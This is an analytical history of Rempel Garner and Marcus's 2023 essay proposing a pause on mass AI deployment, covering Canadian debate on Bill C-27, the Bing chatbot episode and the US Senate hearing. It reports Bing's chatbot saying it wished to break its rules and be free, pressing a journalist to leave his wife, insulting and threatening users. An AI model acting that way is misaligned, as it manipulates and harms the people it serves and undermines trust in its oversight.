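# Michelle Rempel Garner and Gary Marcus's 2023 essay on pausing AI deployment

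## How a Canadian legislator and a cognitive scientist came to write together

Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of the Canadian Parliament, and Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, published the essay *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* on their newsletters in February 2023. They asked governments to let regulated research on artificial intelligence (AI) continue but to hold back the mass release of risky new systems until there was good evidence that they were safe. They presented this as a middle course between leaving the technology companies alone and banning the research outright.

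Rempel Garner and Marcus asked only for a deployment pause, under which companies may keep studying new systems but may not release them to the public at large scale. A training pause goes further and stops companies from building more powerful models, even if no one releases them.

### The authors

Rempel Garner represented Calgary Nose Hill, in Alberta. She had held an economic post in cabinet and been vice-chair of the House of Commons committees on industry, natural resources and health. In the last weeks of 2022, she was one of very few Canadian politicians talking about chatbots.

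Marcus was a professor emeritus at New York University. He had founded and run Geometric Intelligence, a company that Uber bought, and had written *Rebooting AI* with Ernest Davis. He was best known in the field as a critic of deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks on data that underlies most recent AI. He argued for a more honest scientific debate about it in a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, and published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022.

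Marcus had a fairly specific complaint about large language models, the systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. In December 2022 he named four aspects of thought that he doubted current methods would ever deliver: reasoning, abstraction, compositionality (working out what a whole means from its parts and their arrangement) and factuality. On factuality, he argued that a deep learning system keeps no model of the world from which to draw conclusions, so it can produce a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. He also thought the field had long overpromised. His slides *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place* opened a tongue-in-cheek history of AI with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1967 forecast that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation.

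Marcus worried about the technology because he thought it was weak. Even an unintelligent program can do a lot of harm if it is often wrong, always sounds certain, and has hundreds of millions of users. It is also a cheap source of misinformation for anyone who wants one.

### ChatGPT and the bill that came before it

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a web browser could try it. In *The Rise of AI Politics*, the political consultant Jordan Leichnitz wrote that it had 100 million users two months after launch. She also noted that it drew little attention on Parliament Hill in Ottawa, except from Rempel Garner.

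In *AI is changing at warp speed. Government is crawling along behind*, Rempel Garner (2023) recalled trying it the day after its release. Her first thought was an expletive, and then she wondered what the government would do with it.

The government had already introduced a bill, C-27, in June 2022. Two of its parts dealt with privacy in the private sector, and the third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA would require businesses that design, supply or run "high-impact" AI systems to assess the risk of harm and biased output, take steps to reduce it, keep records, and publish a plain description of the system. They would also have to notify the minister if a system caused serious harm or seemed likely to. The minister could order an audit, or order a business to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Businesses that failed to meet these duties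 could face large fines, and the worst conduct would be a criminal offence.

However, AIDA left it to regulations made after the bill passed to define a high-impact system and to set out much of what businesses would have to do. Readers of the bill in 2022 could not be certain whether it would cover a general-purpose chatbot. The bill also did not require pre-deployment review, in which an outside authority checks a system before it can be widely released. Businesses would assess their own systems, and the minister could step in afterwards.

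The House of Commons began debating the bill's general principle, at second reading, in November 2022. New Democrats argued that the AI part, AIDA, dealt with different issues from the privacy parts and deserved a separate vote. The Conservatives wanted AIDA rewritten and moved into its own bill, and they objected to the power it gave the industry minister without independent oversight, according to openparliament.ca's summary of party positions in *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*. On 28 November, two days before ChatGPT came out, one member called AI "a brand new area" and asked a colleague whether the House was ready to legislate on it (openparliament.ca, 2022).

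### A budget speech with a chatbot in it

Rempel Garner raised ChatGPT in the House on 5 December 2022, five days after its release, during debate on Bill C-32, which put the government's autumn budget measures into law. Her speech, recorded in the House of Commons of Canada's *Commons Debates* (2022), is mostly about public debt, inflation, trade and energy. She began with Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed, and returned to her when she reached generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. She said the House had never discussed it, "not once, I checked". That may well have been right about generative AI in particular, though AI regulation had been before the House for a month.

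Rempel Garner then read out a text that ChatGPT had written after she told it to introduce itself to the House of Commons and argue that its development should go unregulated. She called this getting the program to do its own "GR" (government relations, or lobbying). The text was a competent piece of lobbying, with promises of higher productivity and better decisions for Canadians and warnings that regulation would hinder research, raise barriers to entry and stifle innovation.

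Rempel Garner asked the chatbot to argue one side, not whether AI ought to be regulated, as people have sometimes remembered it, so its answer is no evidence that the system leaned that way. Leichnitz made much the same point when she attributed its libertarian tendencies to the prompting. The exercise did show the chamber, where many members had probably never seen the program, that a machine could now draft a passable political speech on demand. Rempel Garner went well beyond that when she told members that ChatGPT came up with "its own type of thought", which Marcus would have disputed. She also said it would likely displace lawyers within a year, but it did not.

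When members of the House responded to her warning, Mark Gerretsen, a Liberal parliamentary secretary, said he would focus on the first half of her speech and asked why Conservatives opposed dental benefits for children. Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois thanked her for her foresight, then asked about reform of unemployment insurance. Her answer to Lemire was the closest she came that day to an AI policy. She wanted training in ethics and in the use of AI, attention to the data that goes into it, and fewer of the taxes and regulations that hold back growth elsewhere in the economy. In early December, she saw ChatGPT mainly as a shock to white-collar work that Canada had too much debt to absorb, and she did not suggest limiting its release.

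She was only about two weeks ahead of Luke Evans, a Conservative in the British House of Commons, who read out a speech that ChatGPT had written at his request in the style of Churchill, as part of a call for more regulation of AI. *British Member of Parliament Reads ChatGPT-Generated Speech and Poem* (2022) describes it as a first for that chamber. By March 2023, another Canadian member had read ChatGPT's list of suggested cybersecurity laws into the record and remarked that AI could now write members' speeches, according to openparliament.ca.

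### The AGI Debate and the January essay

On 23 December 2022, eighteen days after the Cassandra speech, Rempel Garner and Marcus both appeared at the AGI Debate, an online meeting that Marcus organised with Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. *City academic participates in the Montreal.AI debate* (Stevenson, 2023) describes the event as the third in an annual series. The programme, *AI Debate 3*, lists sixteen speakers on five panels, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the computer scientist Yejin Choi. Rempel Garner was the only elected politician. She later told the House that she had spoken in a debate "with Noam Chomsky, if one can believe it" (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #181 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*).

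When Marcus introduced Rempel Garner two months before the essay, he credited her with being among the earliest in government to voice worries about ChatGPT, so he knew something of what she had been saying. The introduction documents a link between them, but it does not show how they met or which of them proposed writing together.

Her talk was more about government than AI. She said nobody knew when AGI would arrive or how governments should approach it. She described their attempts so far as narrow, punitive, and reactive, and said the technology was moving faster than they were. She had sponsored an unsuccessful bill on Web3, a loose name for internet services built on cryptocurrency technology, and had been surprised when it became a partisan exercise. She said that could not be allowed to happen again with AGI.

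The Web3 bill is a mixed example. The summary of the debate of 21 November on openparliament.ca (2022) shows a split along party lines, with the Conservatives in favour and the Liberals, the Bloc and the New Democrats against. Some opponents attacked the Conservative leader over investment recommendations he had made, but opponents also objected to the bill itself, saying that cryptocurrencies were volatile, risky for consumers and useful to criminals. Members may similarly divide by party over AI because they disagree about how far to trust companies or regulators, and goodwill will not remove that disagreement. Still, this was the part of her talk that stayed with Marcus. In *An epic AI Debate*, Marcus (2022) described what worried each speaker. He wrote that she worried about whether elected officials were prepared for AI, and whether they could work together in a nonpartisan enough way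 to get the policies it needed.

In January she published a longer version of the argument, *Government + AI = does not compute* (Rempel Garner, 2023), which follows the talk closely, in places almost word for word. She names AIDA as an example of the narrow, punitive approach, and compares regulating the digital economy through existing institutions to playing an MP4 file on a video recorder. She still sees a role for government. It can pay for broad research that private investors will not fund and legislate on how people build and use the technology, and it answers to the public if rapid change leads to unrest.

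Rempel Garner's more unusual claim in the essay is that governments assume humans are the highest intelligence there is, and so judge every other form of life and every technology by its usefulness to people. She argues that they have no way of dealing with something that could judge us the same way. She uses fire as an example. The law lets people heat their homes with fire but forbids them to burn down someone else's house. If people made fire sentient, and it could decide what to burn according to its own interests, the existing rules would fail because they apply to the person who lights the fire.

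This argument has some force for AGI, but it has much less to do with the chatbots of early 2023, which companies built, ran and could switch off. The illustration also leaves out whoever made the fire sentient. A legislature can regulate that person with ordinary law before the fire gets out. A deployment pause does roughly this, since it binds the company deciding whether to release a system.

In the January essay, Rempel Garner does not go that far. She asks that Parliament, "at the very least", urgently study AGI and related technologies during 2023. She writes that experts disagree about the timing, but that there is an emerging consensus that AGI is definitely coming, probably in the short to medium term. The debate she had just taken part in gives little support for this. By Marcus's account, no speaker thought that current AI was anything like AGI. The computer scientist Jeff Clune,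 among the more optimistic, gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and Marcus offered to bet against him.

Rempel Garner and Marcus disagreed about the technology itself. She thought ChatGPT was a great leap and that something close to human intelligence was not far behind. He thought it was a fluent but unreliable program, built on an approach that might never lead to that kind of intelligence. Either view gave a reason to hold back mass release until somebody had checked the technology. If she was right, governments needed time that they did not have, and if he was right, companies were giving the public a faulty product.

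Neither her December speech nor her January essay contains that conclusion, though. In March 2023, Leichnitz remarked that Rempel Garner had "uncharacteristically" sided with heavy regulation, which fits the joint essay far better than anything she had said before it. In January she had criticized governments for a punitive and "rather pessimistic" approach to AI, but in February she endorsed a pause on release, with severe penalties for misuse. Marcus's influence may explain part of the change. In print, the two of them attributed it to Microsoft's launch of a chatbot in its Bing search engine earlier in February. Within about a week of the launch, newspapers were reporting that the chatbot had threatened its users.

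## What the essay argues and what it proposes

Marcus and Rempel Garner begin with the Bing chatbot. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, at first liked the new Bing so much that he dropped Google, but he changed his mind within a week. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described a two-hour exchange with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February. It called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

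Roose had pushed the chatbot by bringing up Carl Jung's idea of the shadow self, the part of the mind that people hide, and asking it to describe its own with as little filtering as possible. It replied with a list of wishes, including to break its rules and be free. The declarations of love came later, unprompted as far as Roose could tell, and resumed even after he had asked for help buying a rake. He also pointed out that the program could write about hacking or propaganda but could not do either.

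Marcus and Rempel Garner leave these caveats out. They write that the new systems have "demonstrated the ability to manipulate humans", which is too strong for this case. The chatbot pressed Roose for much of an hour and unsettled him badly, but it did not persuade him of anything.

Rempel Garner and Marcus expect some readers to laugh the story off as another Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew after 16 hours for producing racist abuse. They answer that the new chatbots fool people far more easily and have far more users. Microsoft also withdrew Tay voluntarily, but by 2023 it was in a race with Google that seemed to be pushing both companies to release poorly vetted systems. The race matters most to their case because it is why they doubt that a company would withdraw a bad product again.

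### The earlier complaint and the date of the essay

Marcus and Rempel Garner also mention disturbing incidents from months before the launch. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude chatbot in Bing. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the programmer Willison (2023) quoted some of its output, including "You are either ignorant or stubborn." In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, Marcus (2023) put the complaint on a timeline with Microsoft's public promises to build AI responsibly.

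Rempel Garner and Marcus write that Microsoft released the chatbot "likely with prior knowledge" of such incidents. The complaint was on Microsoft's own website, so the company could have known, but that does not show that anyone who approved the launch had read it. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft had apparently missed some cases in its analysis. This explanation is less damning than the one the essay suggests, but it is not reassuring.

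The complaint also helps to date the essay. An appendix to Marcus's Senate testimony gives 11 February 2023, which cannot be right. Roose's conversation took place three days later, and Willison posted the Indian complaint on 20 February as a new twist in the story. Marcus and Rempel Garner write that Microsoft released the new Bing "earlier this month", so they must have published in the last days of February, around the 20th at the earliest. This fits the archive of Marcus's newsletter, where the essay comes directly after his Bing timeline (Marcus, 2023). The two do not appear to have signed any other piece together.

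### Evidence from beyond Bing

Marcus and Rempel Garner also cite other problems from the same few weeks. A science fiction publisher suspended submissions because it had received more machine-generated stories than it could handle. Replika, which offers companion chatbots, changed its policies and caused some users acute distress. Colleges were scrambling to deal with plagiarism, and several Wall Street banks had banned their staff from using ChatGPT.

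Some of these examples support a pause better than others. The publisher's case is strong because the harm came from the volume of stories, which only mass release makes possible, rather than from any single story. The bank bans are weaker evidence because they show institutions protecting themselves without government help, and the only reason the essay reports, from a source at JPMorgan, is compliance. At Replika, a product change hurt people who had already grown attached to the product. That is a reason to be careful before mass release, but it also means that a regulator who orders changes afterwards may do some harm.

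Marcus and Rempel Garner write that legislators have done little and that most governments lack the nimbleness, "or frankly knowledge", to keep up. No country had a comprehensive framework for alignment, by which they mean safeguards that keep an AI system from harming people.

### The status quo, a ban and a deployment pause

Rempel Garner and Marcus see three ways to proceed. One is for governments to leave AI companies alone and trust them to find less chaotic ways of releasing their products. They say they might normally prefer a hands-off approach to a new technology, but they think social media showed that big companies often disregard the consequences.

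Governments could instead ban the new forms of AI outright, a position Marcus and Rempel Garner attribute to the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. But in the passage they quote, Miller asked AI companies to shut down their own research. He doubted that government regulation could achieve this and hoped that moral stigma would, by making AI work shameful. Marcus and Rempel Garner reject a ban because it could deprive the world of advances in science and medicine. They do not address Miller's reason for wanting to stop the research, which was that AI might end humanity. A halt on public release would not prevent that if a system could do it from inside a laboratory.

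Rempel Garner and Marcus favour pausing deployment while research continues under rules on ethics and safety. They call this the obvious "Goldilocks choice", but falling between two other options doesn't make a policy right, and governments had more than three options. For instance, they could have made companies liable for harm or required them to disclose test results, without delaying any release.

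The case for the pause therefore depends on the precedents. New medicines go first to small groups of people and then to larger ones, and a regulator must accept the evidence before each step up. Research ethics boards vet publicly funded studies that affect people. Marcus and Rempel Garner want authorities to judge major AI releases similarly, on "carefully-delineated evidence of safety". They also think the public probably needs to know more about how companies and officials decide on releases, and they want severe penalties for misuse.

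The ethics boards are the less useful precedent. They review plans for experiments, mainly to protect participants. That would suit a trial of a chatbot on volunteers, but it has little to do with whether a product should go on general sale.

Rempel Garner and Marcus use thalidomide as their example of what happens when oversight is loose. Companies sold the sedative in dozens of countries, including Canada, from the late 1950s. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and thousands of their children had malformed limbs. In the United States, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for more data and never approved it. The example supports their point about oversight, because an official who could withhold approval kept the drug off the American market before anyone had shown what it did to unborn children. It isn't evidence of how dangerous chatbots are, and the essay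 reports no harm from them on that scale.

### A chatbot under the proposed rules

Suppose a company has built a chatbot like Bing's and wants to offer it to everyone who uses its search engine. The essay specifies some of what would happen next, but readers have to infer the rest.

1. The company builds and tests the system in its laboratory under government rules. Marcus and Rempel Garner ask for such rules but do not say what they would contain. An ethics board would presumably have to approve tests on members of the public.
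2. The company tries the chatbot on a few hundred volunteers. This follows from the comparison with drug trials. The number is an inference, as is a duty to pass complaints to the regulator, which is where the one from India would have gone.
3. If the results satisfy the regulator, the company moves to a trial with, say, 50,000 people. Some of them will talk to the chatbot for two hours, as Roose did. The essay supplies the principle that wider trials must wait for evidence, again through the comparison with drugs. It would presumably follow that the company must fix any fault the trial turns up and show that the fix works.
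4. The company applies for mass release, and an authority decides on the evidence of safety. This is the clearest provision in the essay, but the authors do not say what evidence would count. The authority might ask how often the chatbot threatens people in long conversations.
5. Somebody publishes the reasons for the decision. The authors want more transparency here but do not say whether it is the company or the authority that owes it.
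6. The chatbot goes on general release, with severe penalties for misuse. It is unclear whether these would fall on users who abuse the system, on companies that break the rules, or on both. The essay has no provision for later updates.

It is unclear where the real Bing would have fallen in this sequence. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* describes a "limited preview" with selected people in more than 169 countries. Marcus and Rempel Garner's only example of large-scale deployment is a chatbot rolled out quickly to hundreds of millions of customers. By that measure, the episode that prompted the essay happened during a trial, which the proposal would allow.

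Microsoft argued that it needed such trials. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that conversations like his turned up things that would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He had a point, but testers in India had already seen this behaviour in November, and it was still there in February. No one had both a duty to review the results and the power to stop the launch.

Microsoft has said that it and OpenAI set up something similar in 2021, a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. But according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, a report by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam on an investigation by The New Yorker, Microsoft tested GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, in Bing in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed it. If that account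 is right, it is better evidence for outside review than anything Marcus and Rempel Garner had in February 2023, because it shows a company bypassing its own review board.

### What the proposal leaves out

Marcus and Rempel Garner do not say how many users make a deployment large-scale. Marcus noticed a similar gap in the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which he signed while asking what exactly would count as more powerful. He and Rempel Garner also do not say whether ChatGPT, which already had a vast number of users, would have to come off the market or could stay because it was no longer new.

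Rempel Garner and Marcus give two different conditions for ending the pause. In one passage it lasts until there is "an effective framework that ensures AI safety", which a legislature could create by passing a law and staffing an agency. In the closing paragraph it lasts until "we can be assured of the safety" of the technology, which depends on engineers and may take far longer. The two conditions could be reconciled by ending the general pause once the agency opens and then making each product wait for its own approval.

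Even then, "assured" sets a very demanding standard. A critic of the March letter complained in Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023) that the letter's safety standard required near-perfect foresight, and the same complaint applies here. Drug regulators don't require that much foresight and approve medicines with known side effects when the benefits are large enough. Marcus and Rempel Garner do not say how much benefit would justify how much risk.

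They also do not name an agency or mention licences or audits after release. Marcus (2023) filled in much of this on his own four months later in *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers to US senators, which link to the essay. He asked for a national AI agency, an FDA-like review that balances risks and benefits, licences, and audits of systems already in use. Small releases for research would need little more than registration. Rempel Garner did not sign these answers, so they show how the proposal could work but not what the two had agreed on.

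The essay also does not address countries that do not join. The historical record on this is mixed. According to BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), a column about the March letter, the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan to put nuclear research under international control, and later treaties on nuclear and biological weapons only partly worked.

A country can pause deployment on its own more easily than it can pause training. It can bar a foreign chatbot from its market, as it can a foreign drug, without asking anyone else to stop research. But it cannot keep out misinformation that people abroad produce with the same tools, and its own companies might lose users and revenue to foreign rivals during the pause.

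### Whether software can go through a drug trial

Bing's chatbot kept changing, unlike a medicine, which has to be tested as a new drug if the manufacturer changes the molecule. Microsoft wrote that it was fixing bugs through daily releases, with larger releases each week. By 18 February, it had limited each conversation to five messages because the chatbot's odd replies came mostly in long sessions, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023).

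A company can repair a chatbot for every user within days, so an early mistake is less serious than it would be with a pill. But the regulator's approval goes out of date much faster. If an authority approves a chatbot on Monday and the company changes it on Tuesday, nobody outside the company has checked the version people are using. The regime would need a rule about which changes require a new review, and a rule that was too strict would delay safety fixes along with other changes.

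A regulator also approves a drug for particular conditions, whereas a chatbot has no fixed list of uses. Microsoft found people using Bing's chatbot for "social entertainment", which it had not fully envisioned. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours light regulation, has argued for fitting oversight to each use of AI. Racial bias, for example, matters a great deal in airport facial recognition but not at all in software that balances a power grid. This approach is sensible for those two systems, but it helps less with a chatbot that one person uses to summarise the news and another confides in about a marriage, because no single sector's regulator covers both uses. A general reviewer could test the most likely and most dangerous uses, but would inevitably miss some.

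The comparison with drug trials is weakest for harms that depend on scale. A drug's side effects occur in the people who take it, so a trial with a few thousand patients can estimate how common they are. A chatbot trial with a few thousand volunteers would probably not have overwhelmed a publisher, and it would reveal little about what happens when propagandists everywhere have the tool. A regulator has to keep monitoring for these harms after release.

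In 2024, Marcus suggested a second model, aviation regulation. GeekWire reported that he told a Seattle audience that flying is very safe because there are rules for designing, testing and maintaining aircraft and for investigating accidents. Maintenance and accident investigation continue for as long as an aircraft flies. Frequently updated software needs something similar, so this model fits it better than the first.

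### Whether governments could run the review

The essay's claim that governments lack the knowledge to keep up with AI is in obvious tension with its proposal that they judge whether AI is safe. A pause would give them time, but it would not by itself give them expertise.

A reader argued in a comment under the essay that no existing agency could understand current AI, let alone legislate on it. The reader said that people have failed for millennia to agree on ethical standards, and that a rule liberals welcome may look harmful to conservatives. The reader also thought that nobody could enforce the standards, that any country or party that felt it was losing would opt out, and that even when someone died, it would be nearly impossible to prove that AI was the cause.

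Marcus gives the best reply in his Senate answers. He would require the company to submit a safety case to outside experts, who could demand more data. Officials would then have to judge evidence, which is easier than understanding the system as well as its builders do. Drug regulators routinely do this with medicines whose workings nobody fully understands. Review before release also addresses much of the reader's point about causes, because the company has to show that its product is safe, rather than a grieving family having to prove that it was unsafe.

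The reply works less well on ethical standards. Marcus mentions a chatbot, available to millions of children, that advised a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Liberals and conservatives can agree to keep that off the market, but they would find it much harder to agree on when a chatbot is politically biased. Enforcement would vary too. Regulators can easily see when Microsoft releases a chatbot to the whole public, but they would struggle to stop people from sharing a model that anyone can download.

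Marcus did not claim that the expertise already existed. McCarty Carino (2023), in *Without AI regulation, the information apocalypse looms, expert says*, quotes him saying that "we haven't put in the work yet as a society". In June he told the senators that he did not immediately see a way to guarantee that chatbots were safe for teenagers, and that current technology probably could not fully avoid such failures. If he was right, a pause that lasted until the public could be assured of safety would have had no foreseeable end for chatbots built like Bing's, unless the authorities accepted less than assurance or kept young people from using them.

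## How the proposal was received and used in 2023

The essay attracted little notice and hardly any press coverage when it came out. The website 3 Quarks Daily reposted it, and a few readers argued with it in the comments. Most of its documented influence came through Rempel Garner and Marcus themselves. Rempel Garner cited it in the House of Commons in April, and Marcus put it before the US Senate in May.

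Marcus and Rempel Garner published slightly different versions of the essay in their newsletters. In the last sentence of Marcus's version, they wrote that governments should think about rules for research while "pausing" the wide release of risky systems. In Rempel Garner's, they wrote "considering a pause" instead. The passage that sets out the proposal is the same in both, and it is unclear which wording came first. The milder wording is closer to what Rempel Garner later told Parliament.

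A columnist for Big Think, an online magazine, wrote that a pause could halt the release of unpredictable tools without stopping research, and credited the idea to Marcus and Rempel Garner. The week before, the columnist had signed an open letter that asked for a different kind of pause.

### The March letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the letter on 29 March 2023. The roughly one thousand early signatories included Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marcus, according to The Week's *Do we need to pause the 'out-of-control' AI arms race*. They wanted companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly.

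The letter proposed a pause on training, whereas Marcus and Rempel Garner wanted a pause on deployment. OpenAI, which had released GPT-4 two weeks before the letter, could have kept selling it to anyone who wanted it under the letter's terms, but could not have trained a stronger successor. The February proposal would have let the company train that successor but required it to keep GPT-4 from the general public until someone had established that it was safe.

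The training pause proposed in the letter might not have affected OpenAI much. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in May 2023 that it was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. A deployment pause would have affected the products it was already selling. But Altman also said that a company might one day have to stop because training itself could create something dangerous, which a deployment pause would not prevent.

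Marcus's reasons for signing the letter were more modest than its terms suggest. He told McCarty Carino in early April that he was mainly worried about misinformation and expected the 2024 American election to be a "train wreck". He feared malicious people more than malicious machines, though he acknowledged that other signatories feared losing control of AI. He also pointed to biologists, who had voluntarily held off on work such as human cloning while they considered the risks.

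Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected that the letter was full of "unhinged AI hype" and drew attention away from harms that were already visible. Her objection is weak against Marcus's own position, because he cited many of the same harms as his reasons for signing. It is stronger against the letter, which sought to restrict future models but not those already on sale.

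By early May, Marcus was saying that he did not expect a training pause to make much difference and had signed the letter calling for one mostly to stand with other critics of the industry. He preferred to stop companies from deploying new models or new versions of current ones. Stopping new versions goes further than the February essay. Taken literally, it would have kept Microsoft from releasing the fixes that improved the behavior of Bing's chatbot.

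### Rempel Garner's speech of 20 April

Rempel Garner brought the essay into the Canadian debate on 20 April 2023, during second reading of Bill C-27. She asked the government to shelve the bill's AI part, AIDA. She compared reading the bill four months after ChatGPT's release to reading a bill on scribes and calligraphers four months after the printing press arrived.

Rempel Garner argued that AIDA would take rule-making away from legislators and give it to a few regulators working in private, when changes this large needed open debate in Parliament. She also said that it focused on punishment instead of Canada's place in an economy driven by AI, and that the final regulations were still years away.

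Both reasons are hard to reconcile with the essay. In February she and Marcus had wanted severe penalties for misuse, and they had wanted authorities to judge each major release on the evidence. For drugs, regulators do that kind of work, not legislators. She could have made the two positions consistent by proposing that Parliament set the standard for release and a regulator apply it, but she did not. Shelving AIDA would also have removed the only measure then before Parliament that would have let a minister order a business to stop using a dangerous AI system.

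In the newsletter version of the speech, Rempel Garner listed seven principles for Parliament to consider. Four had little to do with the February essay. She wanted Canada to coordinate its rules with other countries, teach workers to use AI, address privacy and data ownership, and ask how government would work if humans were no longer the most capable beings. The other three were closer to what she had written with Marcus: government should be nimble, help solve alignment, and champion research while checking safety.

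She cited the essay under the principle about research and safety. In her summary, governments "could enable a pause" in deploying new AI while they set up a process like the one for testing drugs. On this reading, the pause ends at the less demanding of the essay's two end points, when the regulator starts work, whether or not anyone has yet shown that a particular chatbot is safe.

In April, Rempel Garner took a stronger position on alignment than she had in February, when she and Marcus wrote that Microsoft "likely" knew of disturbing incidents before it launched Bing's chatbot. She now treated the company's knowledge as fact and said the launch proved that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself.

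Three members questioned her, and they took the subject more seriously than the House had in December. The record on openparliament.ca shows that Rob Oliphant, a Liberal parliamentary secretary, thanked her and said that Mila, a Quebec AI institute, was working with UNESCO on AI for humanitarian purposes. He asked whether Canada could govern AI well and still use it for good. She replied that the toothpaste was out of the tube and that people now had to put guardrails around the technology. She said her criticism of AIDA was not malicious, since its drafters had written it well before the recent advances, and urged him to persuade his caucus to take AIDA out of the bill.

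René Villemure of the Bloc Québécois asked whether she was concerned about how ChatGPT obtained its data. She called the situation "the Wild West", with no rules, and said Canada would have to work on it with other countries. The claim that there were no rules was an exaggeration, because Canada had had a privacy law for businesses since 2000, though it was not written with chatbots in mind.

Don Davies, a New Democrat, worried that the bill let businesses use personal data in many ways without people's knowledge, and asked Rempel Garner how she would improve it. She agreed that the privacy parts needed many amendments but did not propose any. She said the bill should not go to committee, because it was really two bills and one of them was already obsolete.

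None of the three asked about the pause. Rempel Garner had mentioned it in one sentence of a long speech, as something governments could do, and had not asked Canada's government to do it. She put the proposal on the House record but did not turn it into a motion or an amendment.

### The government's case and the new caucus

The government thought the same events made AIDA more urgent. The Privy Council Office's *Question Period Note* (2023), which officials wrote for Prime Minister Justin Trudeau around the end of May, suggested that he answer questions about advanced AI by saying Parliament had to pass AIDA as quickly as possible. His reasons were to be that the risks were mounting and that Canadians needed to be able to trust the AI systems in use across the economy. Officials also considered the bill consistent with foreign approaches, including the European Union's AI Act. They mentioned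 the March letter in the background section, but not the idea of a deployment pause.

By then the bill had passed second reading and was on its way to committee, which Rempel Garner had hoped to prevent. The government had a good point about time, because if AIDA's regulations were years away, a new bill's would probably be even further off. But officials conceded part of her criticism, writing that AIDA had originally focused on health, safety and discrimination and that the government was planning amendments to cover broader risks.

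Rempel Garner had more success with her call for Parliament to educate itself. On 19 May, Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Rempel Garner, Deacon form multi-partisan ‘emerging tech caucus’* that Rempel Garner and Colin Deacon, an independent senator, were launching a group to study AI, Web3 and similar technologies. She had suggested it to Deacon during a conversation about ChatGPT. They hoped to meet every week or two to hear from companies, academics and civil society groups. At least eight senators had joined, and she said MPs from every party had taken part.

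Unlike a parliamentary committee, the caucus could not summon witnesses or amend bills. Deacon hoped that if it came up with sensible ideas, members could propose them to other parliamentarians. This was a reasonable way to start, since Rempel Garner said that many legislators had privately admitted they needed to catch up on the subject. But the chairs would not name the members, even though Rempel Garner had just criticized AIDA for moving decisions behind closed doors. The Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for growing technology companies, welcomed the caucus and urged it to hear regularly from people selling the technology.

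### An international agency

In April, Marcus and Anka Reuel, an AI researcher, made a separate proposal in The Economist for an international AI agency. Marcus wrote in a later post that its purpose was to find governance and technical solutions that would promote "safe, secure, and peaceful" AI. Rempel Garner had no part in the article, but she mentioned it in her April speech, compared the agency to the international civil aviation organisation and said that Marcus and Reuel "could be on to something".

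The proposal addressed how countries would act together, which the February essay had left out. But Marcus had no detailed plan for getting them to do so. When Senator Richard Durbin asked him in May how the proposed body would get authority over everyone developing AI, Marcus said the question was probably above his pay grade. He argued that companies would want common rules because they might otherwise have to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. That is doubtful, because a company can often satisfy a local rule by changing a product's filters or settings.

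Altman gave Durbin a more practical answer, saying that AI models depended on a limited supply of specialised chips and that the United States had power over the companies involved, so it could set standards that other countries would have to work with. Senator Lindsey Graham replied that no arrangement would work unless it addressed China, and Altman agreed that the controls would need to work globally.

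### Marcus and Altman at the Senate

The hearing took place on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT, much as Rempel Garner had read the chatbot's words to the House of Commons the previous December. Marcus testified alongside Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

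Marcus told the senators that he largely stopped writing about technical questions and turned to policy because Microsoft did not withdraw Bing's chatbot after Roose's article. He had expected the chatbot to make things up, but he had also expected Microsoft to withdraw it, as the company had withdrawn Tay.

In an appendix to his written testimony, Marcus linked to the February essay under the label "Deployment only after a safety case", a phrase the essay does not use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Marcus and Rempel Garner had wanted evidence before release, so the label fairly describes their aim. But it also makes clear that the company has to make the argument, a point they had not specified.

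Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Marcus wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one for new drugs, and said that if a company planned to introduce something to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". Kennedy said he was not sure he agreed. Marcus also wanted a nimble agency with the power to monitor systems after release and recall them, and public funding for research on trustworthy AI. He later said officials should be able to examine a company's systems and data and run their own tests. The review before release came from the joint essay, and Marcus added the recall power, the tests and the research funding.

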